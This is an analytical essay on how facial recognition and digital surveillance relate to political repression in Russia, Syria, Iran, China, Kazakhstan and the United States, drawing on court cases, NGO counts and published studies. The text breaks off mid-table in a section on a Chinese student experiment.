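Moscow connected more than 3,000 cameras to facial recognition software in 2017. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the software covered all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras by September 2020. The city had more than 220,000 cameras by 2022.

The police use a system called Sfera in the metro. A camera photographs each passenger at the gate, and if the software matches the face to someone on a watchlist, officers arrive within seconds or minutes, according to Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*.

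Andrey Chernyshov, a 51-year-old bank employee, held up a home-made anti-war poster in central Moscow in May 2022. A little over a week later, police stopped him entering a metro station on his way to a protest. They released him after a few hours but detained him again on his way home, and an anti-extremism official advised him not to protest because he had a young child. Police detained him in the metro again in June, August and September. The detentions did not completely deter him, since he handed out anti-war badges that June.

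Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in metro stations. All of them were critical of the government and most had joined earlier protests, but some were on everyday outings when police stopped them, including a man going to the theatre with his wife and children and a woman taking her mother to the doctor. Police held them for ten minutes to 18 hours and charged none of them. At least 12 signed a promise not to protest or an acknowledgement that police had warned them.

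The software seems to have identified these people correctly, but it could not determine who intended to protest that day, so the police relied on who had protested before. This approach can be practical for the police even if they are wrong about most people, provided each mistake takes up only a few hours of an officer's time.

### How often police did this

OVD-Info, an independent group that monitors political persecution in Russia, counted at least 141 of these preventive detentions in 2022. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* shows that 121 of them took place on three public holidays, with 37 on Victory Day in May, 43 on Russia Day in June and 41 on Flag Day in August. Police detained another nine people the day after President Putin announced a partial mobilisation for the war in Ukraine.

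Detentions in the metro made up almost two thirds of the 67 that OVD-Info recorded nationwide on Russia Day. Police told some activists they were in a "Russia Day bulletin" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *OVD-Info*, 2022), which meant that officers would have detained them whatever they were doing. But preventive detentions were rare compared with arrests at protests. Police had detained more than 15,000 anti-war protesters by then (The Moscow Times, 2022).

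OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) gives a larger total, at least 595 uses of facial recognition against dissenters. This total probably combines the 141 preventive detentions with the 454 detentions that OVD-Info recorded in the days and months after protests in 2021, since the two add up to exactly 595. If so, it omits other years, but may also include people whom police identified in other ways.

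Police have also used the metro cameras to find men avoiding the draft. The system wrongly flagged one activist, Yulia Zhivtsova, as a draftee, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022). She said the system had used a photo that police took after detaining her at an anti-war protest. Police released her, but charged her with discrediting the army because she had "no to war" tattooed on her palm. In August 2026 police used facial recognition to detain 140 migrants in the metro within a few hours, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty Nedeli (2026), almost as many people as in all the recorded preventive detentions of 2022. Once the cameras and alerts are in place, adding another group to the watchlist presumably takes little work.

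### A rally without mass arrests

The best Russian evidence that surveillance can replace street arrests comes from a Moscow rally on 21 April 2021 in support of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Police had detained thousands of people at protests that winter, but this time they held back and went to people's homes over the following days. Artem Pugachev, a student, woke to officers knocking at his dormitory room, and a court later jailed him for ten days. The evidence included city camera footage of him turning his face towards the camera.

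Within a week of the protest, police had detained more than a hundred people in Moscow and the courts had received more than 180 cases, according to OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022). Officials estimated the crowd at about 6,000. That estimate may be too low, so the authorities prosecuted at most about 3 percent of the crowd that week.

Police often compared camera footage with passport photos, some from expired passports. In a case about an earlier rally, the software matched an activist in a medical mask with a similarity score of 77.87 percent. Of 164 people who told OVD-Info that the authorities had used photos or videos against them, police had detained only 37 at earlier protests. In previous years, the people police pursued after protests had mostly been public figures and activists they knew by sight. The cameras therefore seem to have helped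 police punish people who would once have stayed anonymous.

Whether this reduced repression depends on what the police would have done without cameras. It did if they would have detained 1,000 people on the spot, but if they would have let everyone go home, it led to more than 180 extra prosecutions. Police in some other cities detained large numbers that day, perhaps because they had fewer cameras or because their commanders preferred force. When people protested against the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, police went back to mass arrests.

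### Glukhin v. Russia

The European Court of Human Rights examined the earlier case of Nikolay Glukhin, who travelled on the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Anti-extremism officers found pictures of his protest on Telegram, a messaging app, and identified Glukhin in less than two days. They arrested him at a metro station a week after it. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object", meaning the cardboard figure.

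The Court inferred from several facts that the police had used facial recognition, since no document showed it and Russian law did not require them to record it. Apart from his face, the pictures contained nothing that identified Glukhin, and the police never explained how they had found his name so quickly. Glukhin said officers had told him that the metro's cameras identified him. When the Court asked the Russian government about the use of facial recognition, the government did not deny it and cited a decree on metro cameras as a legal basis for the police's actions.

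This is fairly convincing for the pictures on Telegram, but less so for the arrest in the metro. Glukhin said police had gone to his home an hour earlier, so they were already looking for him in person. The government also said he was not on any list of wanted people. A live system can only find people whose photos are on its list, so either the police had put him on some other list or they found him another way.

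In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the Court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. It found no "pressing social need" to use such an intrusive technology against a peaceful protester. The Court did not rule out police facial recognition, but required detailed rules and safeguards (Cocito, 2024).

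The ruling has had little effect in Russia, which left the European human rights system in September 2022 and refuses to comply. People detained in the metro filed 18 lawsuits with OVD-Info's help, and the lower courts rejected the claim of illegality in every known case.

The case also shows how minor an offence police may pursue once they can identify someone from an image. Officers still had to do a lot of work for a €283 fine, including watching recordings from several stations and visiting Glukhin's home. But without a way to identify the man in the pictures, they might have had no case.

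### Fewer street detentions, longer sentences

The table compares several measures of repression, using OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026), The Insider's *Dissidents by chance* and Political Prisoners Memorial's *Number of 'high treason' and 'espionage' cases this year exceeds total* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Detentions at protests | 1,244 (2024) | 362 (2025) |
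| New political prosecutions | 798 (2024) | 522 (2025) |
| Average sentence in political cases | 6 years (2021) | 8 years (2025) |
| Treason and espionage convictions | 170 (all years before the 2022 invasion) | 468 (2025) |
| Median sentence for treason and espionage | 12 years (2024) | 15 years (2025) |
| Terrorism convictions | 310 (2020) | 1,026 (2024) |

There were 522 new political prosecutions in 2025, the same number as in 2021, the last year before the invasion. The fall from 798 in 2024 is probably smaller than it looks, because the 2024 figure presumably includes cases that came to light later. In December 2024 OVD-Info had counted only 620 cases for that year, according to Meduza's *Murders, torture, imprisoned for speech, and a spike in xenophobia* (2024). If the two counts use the same definition, it is fairer to compare 522 with 620, which gives a fall of 16 percent instead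 of 35 percent.

OVD-Info also does not automatically count treason, terrorism and sabotage cases as political, although these categories have grown most. Political Prisoners Memorial, a Russian human rights project with a broader count, found in its *Barometer of Repression* (2026) that the number of political prosecutions stayed stable throughout 2025 while their severity increased. Its *Politically Motivated Prosecutions in Q1 2026* (2026) describes a "repressive plateau" of about 500 people facing criminal proceedings each quarter. The project's figures include many Ukrainian soldiers whom Russia captured in the Kursk region, so they measure more than the repression of Russian dissidents.

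Courts now impose more prison time in political cases than before the war. In 2025 they convicted about three times as many people, and the average sentence was a third longer. If the averages apply to all of these convictions, total prison time was about four times as high (3 × 4/3). Some defendants will never serve their sentences because they live abroad. In 2025 the authorities opened cases against 37 people for evading the duties of a "foreign agent", a label the government gives to critics, and only two of them were still in Russia.

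Court secrecy makes these trends harder to measure. According to Political Prisoners Memorial's *More than 10 convictions a day* (2026), military courts conceal the names of about two thirds of the people convicted of terrorism. One court hid information about 1,080 cases in a single day in March 2026.

### Who the treason defendants are

Russia's treason cases suggest that better surveillance has not made repression more precise. If it had, most of the people imprisoned for treason would be real spies or committed opponents. The Insider finds that the overwhelming majority of treason and espionage defendants had never been politically active. Many are teachers, businesspeople or IT specialists with no access to state secrets. Ruslan Shadiyev, a nuclear physicist, received 18 years for treason and aiding terrorism after donating about €12 in cryptocurrency. Investigators linked the donation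 to a project helping draft evaders and to units fighting for Ukraine.

Digital surveillance, such as of payment records and messages, presumably helped the Federal Security Service (FSB) find some of these people. But FSB officers also create cases by posing as Ukrainian contacts and drawing people into incriminating conversations. For this, they need someone who answers a message more than they need good information about who opposes the government.

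The war explains much of the increase. Saboteurs have set fire to recruitment offices and railway equipment, and Ukraine's security service bombed the bridge to Crimea in 2022, so some defendants probably did what prosecutors allege. Lawmakers also created new offences and raised the maximum sentence for treason to life. Courts could therefore have convicted many more people even if surveillance had not improved.

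Courts convicted another 284 people of treason and espionage in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the total for the year would be about a fifth higher than in 2025. But the share of new political cases that involve state security fell over the same period, and Political Prisoners Memorial does not yet know why. Convictions can keep rising for a while after prosecutions fall, because trials take time.

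### Why street detentions fell

Detentions at protests fell by 71 percent in 2025. Police may have been preventing protests by watching people more closely, which would be substitution, but the timing fits that explanation poorly. All of Moscow's cameras had facial recognition by 2020, yet police nationwide made more than 15,000 anti-war detentions in early 2022, and detentions rose from 953 in 2023 to 1,244 in 2024.

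The technology later spread to other regions. The company NtechLab said its facial recognition was working in 60 regions by October 2023, up from five in 2021, according to VSquare. Researchers could compare early and late regions in a difference-in-differences study, but neither OVD-Info nor Reuters does so. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares the design and use of Sfera with those of five systems in other countries, but does not estimate their effects. The Russian evidence therefore documents the mechanism well but provides no causal estimate.

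A simpler explanation is that fewer people protested. Russia.Post's *OVD-Info Releases Annual Report on Persecution in Russia* (2026) attributes the fall to a decline in protest as repression intensified. In 2025 courts sentenced 53 people over one gathering in the town of Baymak in January 2024, mostly to between three and seven and a half years in prison. A few such trials could frighten many people who have never heard of Sfera. Fear of the cameras may also have discouraged protest, but the available figures can't separate its effect from that of the trials.

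Emigration also leaves fewer people to detain. In August 2026 Daria Bunkova and Nabi Balabekov handed out leaflets for Yabloko, a legal anti-war party, outside the Supreme Court in Moscow. Police arrested them, and in Mediazona's *Supreme Court, arrest, emigration* (2026) they describe being tortured. They left Russia a few weeks later. Leaving doesn't necessarily put people out of reach, since Kyrgyzstan, a common refuge for Russians avoiding the draft, joined Russia's facial recognition system in 2023. A later edition of the *Barometer of Repression* (2026) finds that lawmakers now prioritize pressuring exiles by means other than criminal law.

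Police also leave many protests alone. In 2025, people in various regions demonstrated at least twice a month over issues such as construction projects and hot water, mostly without interference. OVD-Info's impression is that the authorities allow people to "let off steam" over social problems but still suppress protests about the war or Navalny. Such a policy could reduce detentions without any new technology.

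The cameras have not ended mass detentions in Moscow either. On 17 August 2026, police detained more than 85 people outside the Supreme Court during an appeal hearing over Yabloko's exclusion from the elections, according to OVD-Info's *Elections 2026* (2026). That one-day figure is almost a quarter of the national total for 2025. On 7 November, police rounded up between 150 and 300 people, mostly young, in a central neighbourhood and called it a "preventive measure". Eyewitnesses said officers took "anyone and everyone", according to Meduza's *Moscow police call a weekend sweep of hundreds of young people* (2026).

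Police had one of the world's largest facial recognition networks, but they may have detained people so indiscriminately because they weren't looking for opponents. Detainees reported beatings, military summonses and pressure to sign army contracts. If the aim was to find recruits, any young man was a potential target, and knowing people's political views would not have reduced the number detained.

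Fear, emigration and wartime laws explain the pattern since 2022 better than substitution does. Substitution explains only the decline in street protests, while the other three also explain the longer sentences and the increase in treason cases.

### Internet blackouts and Max

In 2025 the Russian government also began cutting off mobile internet for whole regions. It announced restrictions for the Victory Day celebrations in May, and by June interruptions were almost daily. In July people reported outages in 79 regions. Officials in Ulyanovsk said mobile internet there would not return until the end of the war. In an October survey, up to 72 percent of respondents reported problems with internet access.

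A blackout affects everyone in an area, so it seems to be the opposite of targeted control. The most obvious explanation is defence against drones, which can use mobile networks to navigate and send back video. The authorities cut connections during drone attacks, and facial recognition is useless against a drone. If this is the main reason for the blackouts, they are very weak evidence of how well surveillance works against dissidents.

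But drone defence doesn't explain all the restrictions. In August 2025 the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, began to block calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, which it said was meant to fight fraud. By late November it admitted that it was trying to block WhatsApp completely. Meanwhile, the government promoted a domestic messenger called Max, and some university supervisors threatened to expel students who did not install it. Leonid Spirin, who edits a student news outlet, told OVD-Info that the threats looked like "local zealotry" and not an order from the top. He also said that supervisors at one university faced fines if they failed to comply.

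Cameras can show who attended a meeting but not what people wrote to one another beforehand. The government may want Max because the security services can presumably get those messages more easily from a Russian company than from WhatsApp. If so, blocking foreign services is a broad restriction meant to make later surveillance more precise.

Censorship is another possible motive for the internet blackouts. The authorities have tested "white lists" of approved sites that keep working during a blackout, including government services, banks and domestic entertainment. Re: Russia, a research project, describes this as a change of strategy, from banning particular content to banning everything the state has not approved. White lists are also compatible with drone defence, because they let people reach their bank while blocking a drone from most of the internet. Researchers could test these explanations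 by checking whether blackouts follow drone attacks more closely than they follow protests.

Blackouts also deprive the security services of many of the messages and searches that, in Xu's theory, help governments identify opponents.

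## Evidence from other countries: do digital and violent repression rise together?

Dictatorships that tighten their control of the internet also tend to become more violent, according to the broadest comparison available. But that comparison combines surveillance with shutdowns and censorship. Evidence from Syria's civil war suggests that researchers need to study surveillance separately, because government killings were more targeted where the internet stayed on than where the government restricted it.

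### Expert ratings of dictatorships

Frantz and colleagues use ratings from the Digital Society Project, in which country experts score how governments behave online. They combine six ratings into one index of digital repression: how much a government censors social media, monitors political content there, shuts social media down, shuts the internet down, blocks websites, and provides social networks that it controls. The data cover dictatorships from 2001 to 2017, and the protest analysis includes 88 regimes in 75 countries.

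The table shows their estimates for a one-unit increase in the index, which is slightly more than one standard deviation.

| Outcome in the following year | Average or range | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one anti-government protest with 50 or more people | Average of 58% | −5 percentage points |
| Number of protests, on a compressed scale | Average of 0.82 | −0.07 |
| Torture and political killings | Index from 0 to 1 | +0.07 |

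The second row is hard to interpret because its scale is the square root of the logarithm of the count. For a country at the average, a drop of 0.07 means about a fifth fewer protests. The direction of the protest effect is more certain than its size, which depends heavily on the method. In one alternative model, the chance of protest falls by 35 percentage points instead of 5.

The estimated increase in violence is small in practice. Many regimes' digital scores barely changed in these years, and less than a fifth of the variation in the index comes from changes within countries over time. A quarter-unit rise in the digital score would go with an increase of only about 0.02 on the violence index.

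Frantz and colleagues conclude that digital repression increases torture and imprisonment, but their main violence index covers only torture and political killings. They also use ratings based on the annual human rights reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International. These ratings take political imprisonment into account but don't measure it separately. They also show a positive link with digital repression, though its size varies widely between measures.

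One interpretation of the link is that digital repression complements violence by helping governments find the opponents they want to use it against. In Egypt, for example, the government put spying software on dissidents' phones and had reportedly arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result by 2019.

### Does the violence come first?

A government might also increase digital repression because it has already become more violent. Frantz and colleagues check this with a Granger test, which shows whether past changes in one thing help predict later changes in another. A rise in digital repression predicts more violence the next year, but a rise in violence does not significantly predict more digital repression.

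This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the test cannot rule out that violence also leads to digital repression. The estimate for that direction is positive too, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.43. The test also cannot detect a common cause. A government that fears an uprising may block websites in November and start torturing detainees in January. The blocking would then predict the torture even if it didn't cause it.

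In Cambodia, which Frantz and colleagues use as an illustration, the effects of digital repression are hard to separate from those of violence. Thousands of people protested after a fraudulent election in July 2013. The government responded with violence, temporarily blocked Facebook and closed internet cafés in one province. In late 2014 it set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet. Recorded protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one by 2017, which Frantz and colleagues present as a success for digital repression. But the movement had begun to fade by July 2014, before the monitoring team existed, and the violence may have frightened people more than the blocking did.

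Measuring violence is also a problem. Experts who see a government crack down may raise its scores for both digital repression and violence, even if only one of them changed. Frantz and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis with a separate measure of human rights abuse, and they again find a positive link. However, year-to-year changes in the two violence measures are almost unrelated, with a correlation of only 0.05, so it is a little strange that digital repression predicts both.

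Daminov (2024), in *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?*, gives another reason to suspect a common cause. The study compares 83 non-democracies to find combinations of conditions that go with high levels of covert repression, meaning less visible, non-violent methods such as censorship, disinformation and surveillance. A history of violent repression matters much more than widespread use of the internet and social media, which is not enough by itself. High covert repression goes with a history of violent repression combined with widespread internet use, close ties to other autocracies, or a government that does not base its claim to rule on law and procedure.

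Daminov illustrates the digital combination with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. They differ in how authoritarian they are, but both digitised rapidly in the 2010s, and there is growing evidence of covert repression in both. Daminov suggests that digitisation may have been a turning point, when states that already had a repressive apparatus found cheaper ways to use it.

This method identifies patterns without estimating effects, and we cannot tell from two illustrative cases what either country would have done without the technology. Because the method treats surveillance as part of the outcome, it can explain which states adopt surveillance but not how surveillance affects arrests. Still, if states with violent police are the ones that go on to monitor the internet, monitoring and violence will appear together across countries whether or not monitoring causes any violence. Frantz and colleagues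 reduce this problem by comparing changes within each country, but a long-established security agency could still be causing changes in both monitoring and violence.

### Only one rating in six is about surveillance

The index's most serious weakness for studying surveillance is that five of its six ratings concern blocking, censoring or controlling what people see. The sixth concerns monitoring, but only of social media. None covers cameras, facial recognition or police databases. The data also end in 2017, before most governments had much AI-powered surveillance.

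The index can rise along with violence even when surveillance plays no part. For example, a government could double its internet shutdowns and start shooting more protesters while its monitoring stays the same. Frantz and colleagues test several versions of the index, but each one combines all six ratings. They could have used the monitoring rating alone, though this might not have separated surveillance from censorship, because governments that monitor a lot also tend to censor a lot. The monitoring rating has a correlation of 0.91 with the full index.

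The index also correlates only weakly with two outside counts of internet shutdowns, at 0.20 and 0.25. Frantz and colleagues reply that those counts include many local shutdowns, while their experts rate the whole country. That is plausible, especially since the two counts correlate at only 0.24 with each other.

Their results are therefore reasonable evidence that dictatorships don't become gentler as they gain control of the internet, but much weaker evidence about whether surveillance by itself makes a government more or less violent.

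### Internet access and killings in Syria

Political scientist Anita Gohdes distinguishes surveillance from internet shutdowns. When Syria's uprising began in 2011, the country's internet depended mainly on one state-owned provider, so the government could slow or cut connections nationwide or in particular regions. It also spied on internet users with commercial spyware and sometimes detained people to get their Facebook passwords.

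Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, argues that this gave the government a choice. It could leave the internet on and read messages to find particular opponents, or cut it off, which made it harder for the opposition to organise but lost information about whom to target. Gohdes used software trained on hand-labelled examples to classify records of government killings as targeted or untargeted, then compared regions with different levels of internet access.

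Gohdes (2014) reported early results in which targeted killings made up about a quarter of all killings in governorates (the country's main regions) with full internet access, and less than a tenth in governorates with none. The same pattern appears in the later article.

This supports the claim that selective repression replaces indiscriminate repression, but we can't tell from a share whether the government killed fewer people. The table shows three invented regions.

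| Region | Targeted killings | Untargeted killings | Total | Targeted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No internet | 18 | 182 | 200 | 9% |
| Full internet, fewer untargeted killings | 18 | 54 | 72 | 25% |
| Full internet, more targeted killings | 60 | 180 | 240 | 25% |

In the second region, information lets soldiers avoid killing most of the people they would otherwise have killed indiscriminately. In the third, the government kills almost as many people indiscriminately as before and also hunts down more of its opponents. Gohdes's finding would fit either case. Frantz and colleagues cite it in support of complementarity, but it is evidence about the mix of targeted and indiscriminate violence, not the total amount.

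The government's control of territory could also explain part of the pattern. An army usually has better informers in places it holds, so it targets more precisely there. In places it doesn't hold, it drops bombs and has reason to cut the internet. The share of targeted killings would then be higher in regions with internet access even if nobody was monitoring messages.

One of Gohdes's results makes it less likely that control of territory is the whole explanation. Digital surveillance mattered less where the government had people on the ground to gather intelligence, according to a CPH Tech Policy Brief that summarises her book *Repression in the Digital Age*. If control of territory were driving the pattern, the link should be strongest in those places.

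The evidence on shutdowns is more direct. The Syrian government cut off internet access nationwide seven times between 2011 and 2014. Gohdes finds that it killed significantly more people during these blackouts, especially in regions where its forces were directly fighting the opposition.

One possible reason, which Gohdes considers in an article for Good Authority, is that the government used blackouts to hide atrocities from the outside world. If so, more deaths should have gone unrecorded on days without internet, but Gohdes estimated the number of undocumented deaths and found no such increase. The blackouts look more like part of military offensives, in which cutting communications made it harder for the opposition to respond. They probably didn't cause most of the extra deaths, since the army would have attacked anyway, but they may have helped it kill more people.

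Gohdes also finds that nationwide internet disruptions are associated with more state repression around the world. This makes it more likely that shutdowns explain some of the link between digital repression and violence in the expert ratings. But some shutdowns don't accompany attacks on civilians. For example, Russia's recent cuts to mobile internet seem to be largely a defence against drones.

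### Iran's cameras, shutdowns and headscarf rules

Iran has used both lethal force and fairly mild digital enforcement, but against different things. In November 2019 the government cut the country off from the internet for about a week while security forces crushed mass protests. Gohdes, in the same brief, concludes that the shutdown was meant partly to cover up the violence, unlike in Syria, and to make witnesses censor themselves even after the connection returned.

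Protests broke out again in September 2022 after the morality police arrested Mahsa Amini, a young woman, over her headscarf and she died in custody. The crackdown killed more than 500 people and led to thousands of arrests, according to The Korea Times' *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026). Security forces killed far more people in January 2026, during protests that began over the collapse of the currency, and the government again shut down the internet. The government counted 3,117 dead, including members of the security forces, and human rights groups counted more.

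Between these two crackdowns, Iran automated part of its enforcement of the headscarf law. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission described an app called Nazer, which lets police and approved members of the public report a car if a woman inside has not covered her hair. The user enters the number plate, place and time, and the system texts the owner a warning that police may impound the car. The mission also reported that the authorities used drones to watch for women with uncovered hair and had installed facial recognition at the entrance to a university in Tehran.

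A text message does far less harm than an arrest, so the app could be an example of surveillance replacing harsher repression. It could also have widened enforcement, since patrols could not stop every car in which a woman had taken off her headscarf. The available figures don't show which effect was larger, but milder policing of dress did not make the government less willing to shoot protesters.

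The app also did not make women comply. Kaviani reports in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* that by June 2026 the patrols had largely vanished from the streets and uncovered hair was common, though the law remained in force. Analysts quoted in *Iranian Women Shed Head Coverings as War’s Toll Distracts Authorities* (Jones, 2026) trace the loosening to the 2022 protests and think officials feared provoking unrest during an economic crisis. Iran was also at war with the United States for part of the year. At the height of the conflict, women without headscarves often appeared at pro-government events, according to *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (Said, 2026).

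Hardliners have pushed back. In August the authorities announced a court for "moral security" in Tehran and closer monitoring of dress and social media, and the morality police returned to some streets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court*. But in September the new head of the Basij, a militia that helps enforce the rules, told commanders to deal with headscarves without harming the country's internal cohesion. Enforcement continues, and The Korea Times also reports that the singer Hiwa Seyfizade said a court had sentenced her to four years in prison after a public concert.

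Iran's government eased off mainly because too many women were breaking the headscarf rule at once, and punishing them risked another uprising. Better detection doesn't explain the change, since anyone can see who isn't wearing a headscarf in public. Better surveillance does little to solve the government's problem, except by making milder punishments such as fines and text messages easier to impose on large numbers of people.

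### Who buys surveillance AI

Governments can get these systems from foreign companies. Frantz and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese company Huawei had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian governments by 2019. Israeli companies reportedly sold spyware to others, including Angola, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

Beraja and colleagues, who studied facial recognition in Chinese cities, also collected data on 1,636 international AI deals for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). China made 201 export deals involving facial recognition and the United States made 128.

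Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, and especially likely to do so in years of domestic unrest. Beraja and colleagues find no such pattern in purchases of other advanced technologies from China or of AI from the United States, so cheap Chinese goods or close trade ties would not fully explain the pattern. The link to unrest also matches what they found for police purchases inside China.

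These imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions. A weak democracy may be especially vulnerable, because protest is one of the few things that stop its leaders from ignoring courts or rigging elections. If cameras make protest riskier, leaders can do more of both. But unrest could also lead a government to buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time, in which case the cameras would accompany the decline without causing it. The study does not measure arrests or killings, so it offers little evidence on whether the buyers became more or less violent. A count of deals also can't show how many of the systems worked as advertised.

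### Surveillance in the United States

Courts, elections and a free press might stop a government from using surveillance to repress more people. The United States has been a test of this since January 2025, when a new administration began to expand immigration enforcement. The number of people in immigration detention rose from about 39,000 that month to more than 65,000 in November. The administration was also gathering more data, but Congress had sharply increased the enforcement budget, and White House officials wanted 3,000 arrests a day. Like the arrest quotas in Xinjiang, this target would probably have raised detentions even with poor information.

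Immigration enforcement becomes repressive when officials ignore due process or target people for their views, as they did with Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an article in a student newspaper criticising her university's response to the war in Gaza. Masked agents arrested her in March 2025, and she was detained for six weeks until a federal judge ordered her release. In September another judge ruled, in *AAUP v. Rubio*, that the policy of arresting and deporting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech violated the US constitution.

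The trial also revealed how officials had chosen their targets. An intelligence official testified that analysts had gone through more than 5,000 names, most of them from a website that profiles critics of Israel, and written reports on 100 to 200 people. This work relied more on a public list and staff than on advanced software. The Russian police, by contrast, never explained how they had identified Nikolay Glukhin.

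However, courts usually act after the harm is done. In 2025 the tax agency gave immigration officials the addresses of about 47,000 people. A federal judge found in November that this was unlawful, but the officials already had the data.

Control over other systems is spread so widely that it is hard to hold anyone responsible. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six systems, including Russian and Chinese ones and the number-plate readers of Flock Safety, an American company. It finds that human oversight fails when users don't follow the rules, and that dividing a system among many organisations makes each of them less accountable. Thousands of American police forces can search one another's Flock cameras. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of about 12 million searches and reported in November 2025 that more than 50 agencies had run searches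 connected with protests. Some of these searches may have concerned real crimes, such as vandalism, and a search doesn't mean that police punished anyone. But officers could look up protesters' movements without asking a judge.

Elections have both limited and expanded surveillance in the United States. Some city councils, including those in Austin, Texas, and Evanston, Illinois, moved to end their use of Flock cameras in 2025 after residents objected. Residents of a Chinese county have no comparable way to remove a camera network. At the national level, however, American voters had elected a president who promised mass deportations, and most of the people at risk of deportation could not vote.

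Surveillance has not prevented violence in immigration enforcement either. In January 2026, federal agents shot dead two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, during an immigration operation in Minneapolis. By then, immigration agents had a phone app that could identify people by their faces. Officials blamed both victims, but bystanders' videos contradicted important parts of the official accounts, and the administration wound down the operation in February. People in Iran had filmed killings weeks earlier, but the government there had cut off the internet.

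Journalists and courts expose a larger share of abuses in the United States than in China or Iran, so comparing counts of recorded abuses across countries would make democracies look more repressive, relative to dictatorships, than they are.

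## Self-censorship: when control leaves few arrests to count

Surveillance can reduce arrests by frightening people into silence. Someone who thinks the police read a chat group may leave it, and the police then have nobody to arrest.

Simply learning about surveillance can lead people to censor themselves. In June 2013, news broke that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a large scale. Traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately, according to *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), even though the government had become no less tolerant and its punishments no harsher.

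The paper also models how people choose between speaking and staying silent. Under perfect surveillance, the choice depends on how bold they are and no longer on how much they want to dissent. A timid radical and a timid moderate both say nothing, so a ruler can't tell them apart by what they say.

### Does deterrence count as repression?

Suppose 500 people in a town want to sign a petition against the mayor. Without surveillance, 300 sign and the police punish 30 of them. With surveillance, only 50 dare to sign and the police punish 20. Punishments have fallen by a third, but each signer's risk has risen from 10 to 40 percent, and the number who stay silent has risen from 200 to 450.

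One view is that surveillance has substituted for repression here, because ten fewer people lose a job or spend time in a cell. Someone who decides not to sign a petition is much better off than someone in prison, and counting the two as equal would hide a real improvement.

The other view is that the government is still repressing people, but by threat instead of force. The 250 people who changed their minds have lost the same freedom as if the police had stopped them at the mayor's door. According to Daminov, autocrats see covert methods such as surveillance as cheaper and less politically damaging than overt repression.

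These views are compatible because they concern different quantities. Surveillance can replace acts of punishment and still increase the number of people whom fear keeps out of politics. That number is much harder to measure, because some people stay out of politics because they are content. Experiments can help separate fear from contentment. If researchers randomly choose who reads about surveillance, the two groups should be equally content, so any extra silence among the readers probably comes from what they read.

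### A reminder of surveillance in Kazakhstan

In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) ran a survey experiment in Kazakhstan, where people must register SIM cards with an identity document and the government has intercepted encrypted internet traffic. The 5,025 participants completed the survey online in November 2023. One group read a reminder that the government could access information about their online activity, another read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a control group read only standard instructions.

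Everyone then said whether four things were justified, or chose "prefer not to answer". The table compares the reminder group with the control group on the three political questions.

| Is this justified? | Declined to answer, control group | Change in "justified" (points) | Change in "not justified" (points) | Change in declining (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining protests for political change | 28.6% | −2.5 | −1.4 | +4.0 |
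| Helping Russia avoid Western sanctions | 31.7% | −0.4 | −2.1 | +2.5 |
| Russia's war in Ukraine | 31.6% | +0.9 | −4.2 | +3.2 |

On average, the reminder increased refusals by 3.3 percentage points. It had no effect on the fourth question, about working more than 50 hours a week, so it did not just make people wary of the survey. The result is strongest for protest. The increase is significant only at the 10 percent level for the war and is not significant for sanctions.

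The effect came mainly from the third of respondents who followed foreign news. Their refusals rose by 6.1 points, while everyone else's rose by 0.9 points, an increase indistinguishable from zero. People who follow foreign news were otherwise more willing to answer. Karpa suggests they know better which subjects are dangerous, but also says the others may already have been keeping quiet. If people behave the same way outside surveys, surveillance mostly silences those who could tell others what the domestic media leave out.

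The 3.3-point effect is small, but only a few lines of text produced it. Everyone in the survey already lived under surveillance, and more than 200 people had died in mass protests less than two years earlier. Roughly 31 percent of those who saw no reminder declined to answer, and some of them were presumably already afraid. Promising encryption did not make people more willing to answer, perhaps because they didn't believe the promise.

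In *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, a summary of the study, Karpa presents the result as evidence that repression and information control are complements. The original article takes no position on this, which seems right because the experiment measured what people would say, not what the police did.

### Informers and internet monitoring

Older surveillance states relied on informers, so people had to wonder which of their friends was reporting on them. Xu, in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, tests whether digital surveillance deters people equally well without damaging trust in the same way. (This is the Xu who studied political arrests in Chinese counties.)

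In March 2019, 539 students at two Chinese universities filled in paper questionnaires about a hypothetical dispute. In the scenario, their university was moving them from a new residence hall to an old, badly maintained one without lowering the rent. They could complain to the Ministry of Education online, but the university might interrogate anyone it caught complaining, or record a demerit.

Some students then read that the university had secretly promised benefits to a few of their neighbours for reporting names. Others read that the university could identify people through its internet servers. A control group read that the university didn't know who took part. The main analysis covers 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading. The table shows the effects compared with the control group.

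| Outcome (average) | Informers | Internet monitoring |
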